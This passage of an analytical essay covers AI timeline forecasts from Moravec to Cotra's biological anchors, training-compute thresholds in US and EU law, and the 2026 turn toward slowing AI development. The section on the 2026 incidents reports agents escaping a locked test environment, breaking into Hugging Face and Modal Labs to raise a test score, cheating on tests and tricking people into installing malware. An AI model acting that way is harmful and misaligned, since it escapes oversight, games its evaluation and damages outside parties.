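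| METR's time horizon | Human working time of tasks that AI completes at a stated success rate, by release date | Yes | Direct, for software, machine-learning and security tasks | Unreliable above 16 hours on the 2026 suite; few long tasks with measured human times; cleaner than real work |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Combined benchmark score, by release date | Yes | Direct, for whatever the benchmarks test | No natural unit; inherits leaked questions and other faults in the benchmarks |

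## How the hardware-based forecasts turned out

Moravec and Kurzweil both expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's computing power in the 2020s, so we can now check their forecasts. The hardware forecast should be scored separately from the forecast of what machines would do, because either could come true without the other.

### What $1,000 buys

In January 2025 the chip maker Nvidia launched a graphics card for home computers, the GeForce RTX 5080, at a list price of $999. It has 10,752 small processing units, and each can do one multiplication and one addition at every tick of a 2.62-gigahertz clock. Its top speed is therefore

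10,752 × 2 × 2.62 billion ≈ 5.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s,

a little over half of Moravec's 10^14. This figure is for 32-bit numbers, which are accurate to about seven digits. The card is much faster with cruder numbers and much slower with more exact ones, and an ordinary processor gives a different answer again.

| What one counts | Operations per second for up to $1,000 | Compared with Moravec's 10^14 | Compared with Kurzweil's 10^16 |
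|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions on an ordinary 16-core processor | 2.4 × 10^11 | 1/400 | 1/40,000 |
| 64-bit arithmetic on the graphics card | 9 × 10^11 | 1/110 | 1/11,000 |
| 32-bit arithmetic on the card | 5.6 × 10^13 | About half | 1/180 |
| 4-bit arithmetic on the card | 9 × 10^14 | 9 times | 1/11 |
| 4-bit arithmetic, skipping multiplications by zero | 1.8 × 10^15 | 18 times | 1/6 |

The figure for the ordinary processor assumes that each core completes three instructions at every tick of a 5-gigahertz clock.

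Moravec derived his estimate from vision programs, which repeat the same few steps on every patch of an image. Graphics chips are good at this kind of work, so their speed at 32-bit arithmetic is a reasonable test of his forecast for the 2020s, which was nearly correct by that measure. Adjusting for inflation brings it closer still, since $1,000 in 1998 was worth nearly $2,000 in 2025, and Nvidia's $1,999 card of that year performs about 10^14 operations per second. But Moravec measured computing power in instructions on a general-purpose computer, and an ordinary processor falls short of his figure by a factor of about 400.

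Kurzweil's forecast was less accurate. He counted the calculations a neural network performs at its connections, for which 4-bit numbers are often good enough. Each calculation takes a multiplication and an addition, so the $999 card can do at most 9 × 10^14 of them a second. His formula gives 5 × 10^16 for 2025. Even with twice the budget to allow for inflation, his forecast is about thirty times too high, or five years too early at one doubling a year.

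Ordinary processors fell behind because of heat. Until about 2005, engineers who shrank a transistor could also run it faster without making the chip hotter, an effect called Dennard scaling. When that ended, clock speeds levelled off at a few gigahertz. Manufacturers put several processor cores on each chip instead, which helps only if a program can divide its work among them. Graphics chips were less affected, because the work of colouring millions of pixels is easy to divide into thousands of identical small jobs. The arithmetic of neural networks can be divided in the same way.

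Moravec's article *Rise of the Robots*, from about 1999, mentions a $1,600 laptop that ran at just over 500 MIPS. Speed doubled about every three years between that laptop and the processor in the table, and about every 18 months between the laptop and the card's 32-bit figure. The 18-month pace best fits Moravec's published dates.

Moravec had not expected graphics chips to make the difference. In his 1998 exchange with Dan Clemmensen, printed with Hanson's comments, he included graphics hardware among the special chips whose advantage might be brief. Clemmensen replied that whenever ordinary processors catch up with special hardware, its makers find a harder job for it, and he turned out to be right about graphics. Moravec had also expected the last thousandfold gain to require quantum components, but manufacturers achieved it with silicon transistors.

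Moravec's 1988 forecast, which used the lower brain estimate of 10^13 operations per second, came true early. He wrote in *Mind Children* that, if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that level before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would reach it by 2030 (quoted in reader comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky, 2021). In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10^13 operations per second, as Moravec noted that year. By 2017 a graphics card costing about $700 could perform as many operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic.

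Memory lagged far behind. Moravec's diagrams rated brains by storage as well as speed, and he estimated the human brain's storage at about 100 trillion bytes. The $999 card has 16 billion, about a six-thousandth as much. In December 2000 he also expected 100 billion bits (12.5 gigabytes) of working memory to be standard in computers within five years, but ordinary computers took at least ten years longer.

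### What *Mind Children* predicted

Yudkowsky's essay is largely a dialogue with imaginary opponents. The first, Moravec in 1988, predicts human-level AI in "2010 or thereabouts", which Yudkowsky treats as a failed forecast. Several readers objected that Yudkowsky had misread Moravec's book.

The passage about supercomputers supports them, because it gives 2010 as a date for hardware. Another reader pointed to page 68, where Moravec writes of "human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028. A third found predictions in the book of human-equivalent power in a personal computer in 40 years and of machines that surpass people in every important way within 50. Yudkowsky replied that Moravec might have revised his argument between 1988 and 1998. That is possible, but the quoted passages come from the 1988 book.

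On the fairest reading, Moravec expected human-level machines around 2028 and machines clearly more capable than humans by about 2038. Neither date has passed, so it is too early to call his timing wrong. His forecasts from the 1970s, which put human equivalence in the following decade, were wrong.

### The order in which abilities arrived

Moravec also predicted the order in which machines would gain abilities, and this prediction is easier to check. In *Rise of the Robots* he described four generations of general-purpose robots.

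| Generation | Computing power (MIPS) | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard-like, by 2010 | 5,000 | Almost any simple chore, following a fixed program |
| Mouse-like | 100,000 | Improve with practice, through built-in rewards and penalties |
| Monkey-like | 5 million | Rehearse tasks in a simulation of objects and people |
| Human-like, by 2040 | 100 million | Reason abstractly and generalise |

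He expected the last generation to combine monkey-like robots with the descendants of theorem provers and expert systems. In his scheme, machines would learn to tidy a house decades before they could discuss a book.

Instead, as Gwern put it in a question prepared for Moravec, language models write, code and reason well but are "physically incompetent", and robotics is still confined to the factory. Driverless taxis are an important exception, but they do one job, and no robot that could do almost any simple chore existed by 2010. Moravec correctly foresaw one household product, a small vacuum cleaner that fits under furniture and returns to a dock to recharge and empty itself. He expected its sales to pay for machines that dust, scrub and pick things up, and then for the universal robot. Robot vacuum cleaners have sold in the millions, but they have not led to a universal robot.

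The result is odd because Moravec was known for noticing that machines find reasoning easier than perception, an observation now called Moravec's paradox. In *The Universal Robot* he explained it by evolution. Rational thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so the brain is badly organised for it, while every animal inherits well-tested skills of sight and movement. Even so, he expected abstract reasoning to come last, because he thought a robot had to understand objects and people before it could reason about them. Language models instead learned from what people had written about the world, without first learning to act in it.

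*Rise of the Robots* also proposes a test of the theory. Moravec wrote that if computing power does not lead to human abilities, we will eventually find animal or human skills that robots lack even when their computers match the power of the whole brain. An ordinary processor now exceeds his rating for a mouse, but nobody has built a robot with a mouse's agility. In his 2021 essay, Yudkowsky made a similar point about the supercomputers of 1988, which by the same theory should have come closer to the vision and agility of spiders. Moravec could answer that far fewer engineers worked on robots than he had hoped. Still, the evidence from movement, the field he knew best, currently goes against his theory.

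In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and scored 86 per cent as correct. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to grade the predictions for that year in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and they judged only about two-fifths to be true or mostly true. In a later round, on predictions for 2019, the share was about a quarter. Many of these predictions concern displays, phones and other consumer products, so the scores are better evidence about Kurzweil's general reliability than about his predicted date for computers matching the brain.

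### Training compute against run-time compute

The charts covered only the compute needed to run a system, but for language models, training turned out to be the larger obstacle. GPT-3 has 175 billion adjustable connections and needs about two operations per connection to produce a token, or 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP in total. At ten tokens a second, it uses 3.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain.

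Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. If the $999 card ran at a third of its top speed and had enough memory to hold the model, it would need

3 × 10^23 / (5.6 × 10^13 / 3) ≈ 1.6 × 10^10 seconds,

or about 500 years. A chart of what $1,000 buys can show when running such a system becomes cheap, but the date when somebody can create one depends on the largest budget available.

Yudkowsky argues that nobody could have expected Moravec to know this in 1988. At the time, AI programmers wrote methods of searching for chess moves and ran them, and they could train neural networks only a few layers deep. As late as 2007, the best entry for the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings, averaged the answers of 107 models. Its makers had no standard way to turn more computing into one much better model.

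Moravec foresaw that factories might train robots on supercomputers 1,000 times as powerful as each robot's own processor. For a human-like robot, that supercomputer would run at 10^17 operations per second and do about 3 × 10^24 operations in a year. This is about ten times the computation used to train GPT-3 and about a sixth of the usual estimate for GPT-4. It was a good guess, but he did not use it to calculate his forecast dates.

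He was less accurate about who would pay. By 1998 he had lowered the budget he assumed to what a household could afford, but in the 2020s companies spent billions on computers for AI. He came close to predicting this when he told Hanson that Microsoft or another company might give its researchers far more computing power, though he thought this would speed up the work only "somewhat". Microsoft later paid for much of the computing behind OpenAI's models.

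### Skill and luck

Some recent writers regard Moravec as vindicated. Albanie calls Moravec's claim that AI performance follows hardware one of the most consequential sentences in the field's literature. He infers from it that the much larger computers due in the next few years will bring further gains, not a plateau. Gwern's questions of April 2026 refer to Moravec's "vindication" as a settled fact and describe his 1988 hardware forecast as "remarkably accurate". Gwern drew them up quickly with the help of AI models, so they are better evidence of Moravec's current reputation than of his accuracy. Below them, Gwern printed a revised list generated by GPT-5.5 Pro, which includes the question of which part of the forecast was "genuinely right" and which was "accidentally right".

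Moravec deserves credit for the central claim. When researchers got far more computing, they found methods that could use it, and several abilities that had resisted decades of clever programming appeared within a few years. Carl Shulman, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, argues that computing is the likelier source of most of the change, because the computing that AI researchers use has grown by many powers of ten while the number of researchers has grown by only a few. Vanessa Kosoy replied that even a steady number of researchers keeps producing better algorithms. Shulman's argument therefore supports giving computing a large share of the credit, but it doesn't show that ideas are unimportant.

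The accuracy of the dates owes more to luck. Moravec left out training, which would have made the dates later, and he assumed a tiny budget, when a realistic one would have made them earlier. GPT-4 shows roughly how large these two mistakes were. Its training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Spread over 100 days, that is 2.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which is 23,000 times Moravec's figure for a brain, or between 14 and 15 doublings. The machine probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars, several hundred thousand times his $1,000, which is worth about 18 doublings in the other direction. The two mistakes largely cancel, which nobody in 1998 had a reason to expect.

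It is also unclear what to conclude from computers reaching 10^14 operations per second, because Moravec obtained that number from the retina and no one has since shown that it is right for the whole brain. GPT-3's modest run-time needs suggest that a machine can do some human tasks with much less computing power, and the state of robotics suggests that 10^14 operations per second is not enough by itself for others.

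### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a long draft report that kept the comparison with biology but added a training step. She wanted to date "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Her calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate the computing needed to run a neural network comparable to a brain.
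2. Estimate how much training that network would need, which gives a total in FLOP.
3. Project how much computing a developer could buy each year, from falling prices and rising budgets.
4. Lower the requirement each year to allow for better algorithms, and find the year in which a developer can afford it.

The amount of training depends heavily on the horizon, which is roughly how long the network has to act before it can learn whether it did well. If F is the computing for one second of activity, H the horizon in seconds and D the number of training examples, then

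training compute = F × H × D.

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, F is 10^16 and D is 10^13. Multiplying these by the horizon in seconds gives 10^29 FLOP for a horizon of one second, 6 × 10^34 for a week, and 3 × 10^36 for a year. Training GPT-3, then the largest language model, had taken a few times 10^23 FLOP.

Cotra weighted several biological comparisons, or anchors, including the computing a human brain does as a person grows up and the computing all animal brains did during evolution. Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), gives the evolutionary figure as 10^45 FLOP and notes that nematodes, which are tiny worms, account for nearly all of it. Cotra's median date was in the early 2050s. By 2022 she had moved it to 2040.

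#### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thought Cotra had repeated Moravec's mistake with a different biological number. In his view, the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first can be usefully graphed, and the brain can't be used to fill in the other two because an AI would use computation differently. He compared the method to noting that a brain runs on about 20 watts and concluding that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts.

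In step 4, Cotra accounted for improving knowledge by assuming that better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a task every two to three years. Yudkowsky applied this rate to the past. It implies about a fiftyfold improvement between 2006 and 2021, so the techniques of 2006 should have been able to reproduce any AI result of 2021 with 50 times the computing. He found this absurd, because researchers in 2006 could hardly train a network of a dozen layers.

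Cotra replied in the comments that she defined the quantity differently, as the amount a large team of good researchers would have to spend if they started in a given year and worked on the task for two to five years, inventing new techniques if needed. She thought such a team could have matched AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more computing, but was not sure how much more. Her definition answers the charge of absurdity, but it makes the quantity very hard to measure because nobody ran those projects.

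Yudkowsky also noticed that 2050 was 30 years after the report. Charles Platt had joked that forecasts of human-level AI always put it 30 years away. The coincidence is suspicious, but it doesn't show an error in the calculation.

#### Alexander's diagnosis

According to Alexander, by February 2026 most people in the debate expected human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and Cotra's original median looked much too late. He thought most of her premises had held up, since AI had improved through larger training runs and companies had increased their spending roughly as she expected.

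Alexander relied on a 2025 review in which John Crox compared the model's assumptions with data from Epoch AI. Crox reviewed Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which added the possibility that AI speeds up AI research and so moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Both versions assumed that "effective compute" (the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) would grow 3.6-fold a year. Epoch's data showed 10.7-fold growth. Most of the difference came from algorithms, which improved by about 200 per cent a year rather than the assumed 30 per cent.

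A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Alexander describes the distance to human-level AI as about twelve powers of ten. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, covering that distance takes

12 / log₁₀ g years.

A g of 3.6 gives 21.6 years, and a g of 10.7 gives 11.7. Correcting only the assumption about algorithms raises g to about 8.3 and gives 13.1 years, which accounts for most of the gap. The full models give different years because their growth rates change over time. Crox entered Epoch's figures into Davidson's version and got 2030.

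Alexander reports that the estimate barely changes if one deletes all the anchors that critics had mocked except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. Moravec's date also depended more on the doubling time than on his estimate of the brain's computing power. A mistake in an anchor multiplies the computing requirement once, while one in a growth rate compounds every year. A forecaster who assumes growth of 30 per cent a year when the true rate is 200 per cent will be off by a factor of 2.3 after one year and about 4,000 after ten.

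Cotra had warned readers that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and invited them to change her figure. The blogger Nostalgebraist had singled out the passage at the time as a reason for extra caution. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, later criticised the model for treating algorithmic efficiency as a single fixed number, which made the final range of dates too narrow. The model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to a date as early as the median in 2026.

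#### How fast algorithms improve

Cotra's main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown of how much computing networks needed to match AlexNet at recognising images. By 2019 the most efficient one needed 44 times less than AlexNet had in 2012, a halving every 16 months. She also had figures for other kinds of software. She chose a slower rate because researchers could aim directly at those narrow benchmarks but not at transformative AI.

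If the computing needed halves every h months, efficiency grows by a factor of 2^(12/h) a year.

| Estimate | Halving time | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 2 to 3 years | 1.3 to 1.4 times |
| Grace's 2013 survey of six fields, as summarised for Cotra | 13 to 36 months | 1.3 to 1.9 times |
| Matching AlexNet, 2012 to 2019 | 16 months | 1.7 times |
| Solving a standard set of optimisation problems, 1996 to 2017 | 13 months | 1.9 times |
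| Epoch's figure for frontier AI, as Alexander gives it | 7.6 months | 3 times |

Even without her adjustment, the AlexNet result would have given Cotra only about 70 per cent a year. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task and researchers had already made the obvious improvements, while the newest systems still had plenty of room for improvement. He says the measured rate can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

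A chess comparison in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay shows the same effect. A modern program could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. Running the old program on modern hardware gave a gain of well over a thousandfold, so hardware looks more important. But no practical amount of hardware would bring the old program up to the standard of 2015, and by that measure software looks far more important. The rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the target chosen.

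The uncertainty is large even for language models alone. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI and MIT estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, which is equivalent to a yearly gain of between 1.8 and 5.3 times. If computing also grows 3.6-fold a year, as in Epoch's data, a combined gain of twelve powers of ten would take about 15 years at the slowest rate and 9 at the fastest.

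#### The reply to Alexander

Alexander concluded that Cotra had a sound method and one badly wrong input. A critic replied that Yudkowsky's objection to the method still stood, because averaging several estimates reduces error only if each has some connection to the quantity being estimated. In the critic's view, a calculation that depends mostly on worms has no such connection, and its inclusion should have made people doubt the process that produced the other estimates, even though the extreme anchors cancelled out.

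The critic also disputed Alexander's claim that no new paradigm had appeared. Since 2024, developers have improved results by letting models reason at length before they answer, which uses more run-time compute. GPT-5 needed perhaps two or three times as much training compute as GPT-4, while earlier models in the series had each needed roughly a hundred times as much as the one before. If much of the recent progress came from run-time compute, a forecasting model based only on training compute is partly wrong about the cause. Another reader answered that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it cannot replace many more tenfold increases in training compute.

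Alexander's reading fits the record to 2026 somewhat better. Yudkowsky suspected in 2021 that the GPT design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, but developers have since got much more out of closely related networks. Still, Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's median was too late, and he said so before the data on algorithms came in. The corrected date of 2030 has so far matched only what people expected in 2026. Because those expectations rest partly on the same trends in computing and algorithms, the match is weak evidence that the method works.

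## Whether measurement is what made AI risk credible

The dates and documents only partly support the idea that measurement made people take AI risk seriously. Since 2023 several governments have written a figure for training compute into their rules, and an international scientific assessment has relied on the growth of that compute. Moravec's charts never had this kind of credibility, but an institution can use a measurement without having been persuaded by it.

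### Compute thresholds in law

President Joe Biden signed the first of these rules on 30 October 2023. Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), developers had to tell the US government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how it had performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the limit was 10^23. Companies also had to report computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach the main threshold in

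10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

or about 12 days. By the usual estimate, training GPT-4 had taken about a fifth of 10^26 operations, so Biden was aiming at models larger than the leading one of the day.

He gave no reason for the figure where he set it, and it applied only until the Commerce Department wrote a fuller definition. His general reason for acting was "the rapid speed at which AI capabilities are advancing", and he cited no data for this trend there. He also told the Department of Energy to build tests that could assess "near-term extrapolations of AI systems' capabilities". But he defined the danger by what models could do, such as help non-experts make weapons, find and exploit software weaknesses, or evade human control.

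European lawmakers explained their threshold more fully. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and therefore to pose a systemic risk, unless its developer can show otherwise. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* explains that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities" and that training compute is "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". The law's stated reasoning now includes the inference from computing to ability that Moravec had to support with chess and anecdotes.

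The lawmakers also recognised the weaknesses of this approximation, so they wanted officials to adjust the threshold as algorithms and hardware improved and to supplement it with benchmarks. The European Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold, based on criteria such as its autonomy and number of users. Researchers at Epoch AI and MIT estimated that the computing needed for a language model to reach a given performance halves every eight months. At that rate, it falls to an eighth in two years. If the threshold stayed the same, a developer could match the performance of a 10^25-operation model from August 2024, when the Act came into force, with about 1.25 × 10^24 operations in August 2026, and the presumption would not apply.

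California's frontier AI law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview, gives January 2026 as the law's starting date and lists its main duties as publishing safety frameworks and reporting critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

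This shows that lawmakers accept training compute as a rough guide to ability, but not that a chart of it convinced them to regulate. A threshold in operations is convenient because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. Lawmakers worried for other reasons would still need a way to decide which models to cover.

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Trump's own order of June 2026 instead selects models by classified tests of their hacking ability and asks companies to take part voluntarily. His administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. In both cases officials were responding to what particular models could do and did not need a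 trend.

### Trends in the International AI Safety Report

Of the assessments, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws most directly on the new series. More than 100 experts contributed to it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union nominated advisers (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The experts attribute AI's rapid advance to more computing, better algorithms and larger datasets. They describe exponential growth in computing since 2012 (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*), which is also the year OpenAI's 2018 chart begins.

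The governments that commissioned the report had already decided, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, that the subject needed attention. The reason given in the summary, which barnoldlaw (2026) quotes, is that a clear understanding of the risks lets institutions "act in proportion to their severity and likelihood". The experts make no specific policy recommendations. In AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, Bengio emphasises "significant leaps in model capabilities" and the gap between the pace of the technology and that of safeguards. Measurement helped the experts describe the problem, but their report came too late to have caused the governments' decision.

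### Official action before and after ChatGPT

If measurement persuaded governments, they should have begun to respond soon after the measurements appeared. The table lists the main series of measurements alongside some official actions.

| Date | Measurement | Official action |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | OpenAI charts training compute | |
| January 2020 | Kaplan and colleagues publish scaling laws | |
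| January 2021 | | US law on AI research takes effect |
| April 2021 | | European Commission proposes the AI Act |
| September 2021 | | UK publishes a national AI strategy |
| October 2022 | | US restricts sales of advanced chips to China |
| November 2022 | *OpenAI releases ChatGPT* | *OpenAI releases ChatGPT* |
| October 2023 | | Biden sets the 10^26 threshold |
| November 2023 | | Governments at Bletchley commission the safety report |
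| August 2024 | | AI Act comes into force, with the 10^25 threshold |
| March 2025 | METR introduces its time horizon | |

Governments had begun to address AI's risks before ChatGPT. The US law of 2021, now in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* and related sections, mainly organised research, but Congress also told the government's standards agency to write a voluntary framework for managing AI's risks. More than a year before ChatGPT, ministers wrote in the British strategy that they took seriously the long-term risk from human-level AI with the wrong goals, the kind of danger that Bostrom and Joy had worried about.

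However, none of these early actions addressed the possible danger of large models by limiting them or requiring developers to report on them. The Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI systems by their use, such as hiring or policing, and had no special rules for general-purpose models. The chip restrictions depended on measured computing power, but American officials justified them mainly by citing China's military use of that power. OpenAI's chart had been public for four and a half years when ChatGPT appeared, and Biden signed his order eleven months later.

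METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, the series that measure ability most directly, appeared after both thresholds were in place, which rules out the version of the common explanation that relies on them. Only the training-compute series and the scaling laws came early enough to have influenced the thresholds. The timing of ChatGPT's release fits better, although a single sequence of events can't show that it was the cause.

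### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio had done much of the work that made neural networks practical, and they shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun. When Hinton and Bengio began warning about AI in 2023, politicians and journalists listened.

Hinton left Google that May so that he could speak freely. He told interviewers that he had expected machines to surpass people in 30 to 50 years or more, and no longer thought so. He was impressed by how much knowledge the new language models contained. He said that a brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest models had at most about a trillion, yet GPT-4 contained far more knowledge than any one person. He reasoned that the models might therefore have a better way of learning than brains do. He added that identical copies of a model can share what each has learned,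 which people can't do.

Moravec expected machines to match human abilities once their computing power caught up with the brain's, whereas Hinton saw a machine with perhaps a hundredth of a brain's connections doing things that he had expected to need many more.

He also knew about the trend before it worried him. In 2020, after OpenAI released GPT-3, he joked that extrapolating its performance showed that the answer to life, the universe and everything was 4.398 trillion parameters. He issued his warnings three years later.

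Bengio's account is similar. He had known the arguments about AI risk for years, but says he began to take them seriously when ChatGPT arrived. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that he had once thought human-level AI was between a few decades and a century away, and now thought it could take between a few years and a couple of decades.

Both men said they changed their minds mainly because of what the systems could do, and neither gave a fitted curve as his main reason, though people are not always right about what changed their minds. Anyone who had fully trusted the scaling laws in 2020 would have been less surprised by GPT-4.

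Measurement had an indirect influence. The scaling laws made it easier to justify the cost of much larger models, and OpenAI then built the ones that impressed Hinton and Bengio. Dario Amodei, later Anthropic's chief executive, co-wrote OpenAI's 2018 analysis and the scaling-laws paper. Such charts may have done more to persuade people by helping developers decide what to build than by being shown to officials.

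### The letter, the essays and the incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped a locked test environment and also broken into Modal Labs to raise their test score (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He said it had forced the company to pause training, and that developers might have to slow down to give society time to adjust. Actual harm, though limited, had influenced a leading advocate of fast progress.

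A week later, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter, reproduced in full in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, contains no trend data and does not mention the breach. The signatories' main reason is that leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", after which progress might outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results.

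Their individual statements show where that belief came from. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now rather wished they were harder to find. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, expected models with significantly greater consequences for misuse every couple of weeks. An OpenAI colleague who signs as viemccoy cited "recent events" as proof that the problem needed more resources. These people saw progress at their jobs, and many of them needed a public chart less than a government minister would.

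Anthropic, however, cited its own research on AI that improves itself when it endorsed the letter. Jared Kaplan, who led the scaling-laws study and is now the company's chief science officer, signed it. Support varied between companies. On 28 July, signatories made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's, according to a count that used rough staff numbers from LinkedIn.

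The state legislators who had sponsored the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI safety laws relied on incidents. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) listed agents cheating on tests, hacking real companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software, and called this "a warning shot to us all". It also complained of the "breakneck pace" of development, without giving figures, and asked the companies to agree on a way of slowing down that outsiders could verify.

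#### Amodei's two reasons

Amodei combined both kinds of evidence. Earlier in the year, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had argued from the speed of progress. He wrote that in four years models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Even this argument compares visible ability at two dates, and readers can follow it without a logarithmic scale.

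By September, Amodei (2026) wanted developers to slow down, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One was that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about that summer, as models increasingly helped to build their successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, as Mint reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*. He warned that within six to twelve months, more powerful agents with similar faults could set up lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

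The two reasons support different parts of this warning. The attack is evidence that agents sometimes do harmful things nobody asked for. The rate of progress alone would show only that models were becoming more capable, but together with the attack it is evidence about how much damage such agents could soon do. Without it, the attack might look like a contained accident.

Amodei's general concern about AI's dangers predates all of these series. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, two years before OpenAI's chart. The evidence of 2026 changed his view of how quickly companies should develop AI.

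#### When a measurement did cause alarm

The strongest evidence that measurement directly persuaded people came in the autumn. In *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three journalists reported on 20 November that fears of an AI catastrophe were higher than ever. They attributed this to a report, apparently METR's October assessment, that AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's development. Similar evidence from OpenAI added to the alarm.

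The same week, California politicians proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. US Representative Lori Trahan updated her FRONTIER Act to include catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself. The timing suggests that measurement mattered, but the July attack and Amodei's first essay had already put the subject on the political agenda. METR had also measured something closer to the feared danger than training compute is, because AI that speeds up AI research is the usual explanation of how people might lose control.

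On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. He said the company wanted stronger safeguards first and that no safety incident had caused the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

### Other differences between the periods

When Joy published his warning in 2000, he was a distinguished engineer but did not work on AI, and the AI profession's own panel was sceptical of the danger in 2009. By 2026, several of the field's best-known scientists and the heads of two leading companies were giving the same warning. A minister can notice this change in expert opinion without knowing anything about computing.

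Moravec and Kurzweil published mainly in popular books, whereas OpenAI, METR and Epoch AI publish datasets and describe their methods, so the staff of an official assessment can check and cite them. This advantage comes partly from measurement, because a clear method makes a claim easier to check, and partly from the institutions behind it. Even so, Sarma and colleagues think the field depends too much on models that outsiders have not tested, and they want forecasters to be independent of the organisations whose future they predict.

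The effect of money, which AI research lacked in Moravec's day, is harder to assess. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its public share sale in November 2026, the largest in history according to UA.News. Governments have reason to listen to an industry of that size, whatever its charts contain. But critics, as Amodei acknowledges, have long accused Anthropic of using warnings as advertising or to obtain rules that suit it. A company can also use its wealth to resist rules.

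In climate science, a measured trend was evidence of risk because a theory already linked it to harm. Charles David Keeling began his continuous record of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958. By then physicists had known for about a century that the gas absorbs heat, and Svante Arrhenius had calculated in 1896 that doubling it would warm the Earth by several degrees. In the modern approximation, raising the concentration from C₀ to C traps an extra 5.35 × ln(C/C₀) watts per square metre, or about 3.7 watts for a doubling. The rise Keeling measured therefore implied warming from the start. Nobody has a comparable formula for calculating harm from training compute, or even from a time horizon. Even with the physics established, governments took 30 years from the start of Keeling's record to set up an international panel to assess the evidence.

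### Belief in progress and belief in danger

The new data have not produced agreement about dates. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing put human-level AI in the 2030s. A large survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The second date also depends on employers adopting the machines, but that alone does not easily explain a 69-year gap. Rewording a question can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. The RAND team found that people with similar training who look at the same data "often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk".

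Forecasts also do not simply follow the charts. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that produces a podcast on AI, calls METR's graph "very influential". Yet during 2025, when METR's measured horizon grew about fivefold, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus moved their date for strong general AI from July 2031 to November 2033. Two reasons were disappointment with what the models could do outside mathematics and programming and the growing cost of letting them reason for longer. Opinion swung back in early 2026, after Anthropic released agents that people found more useful.

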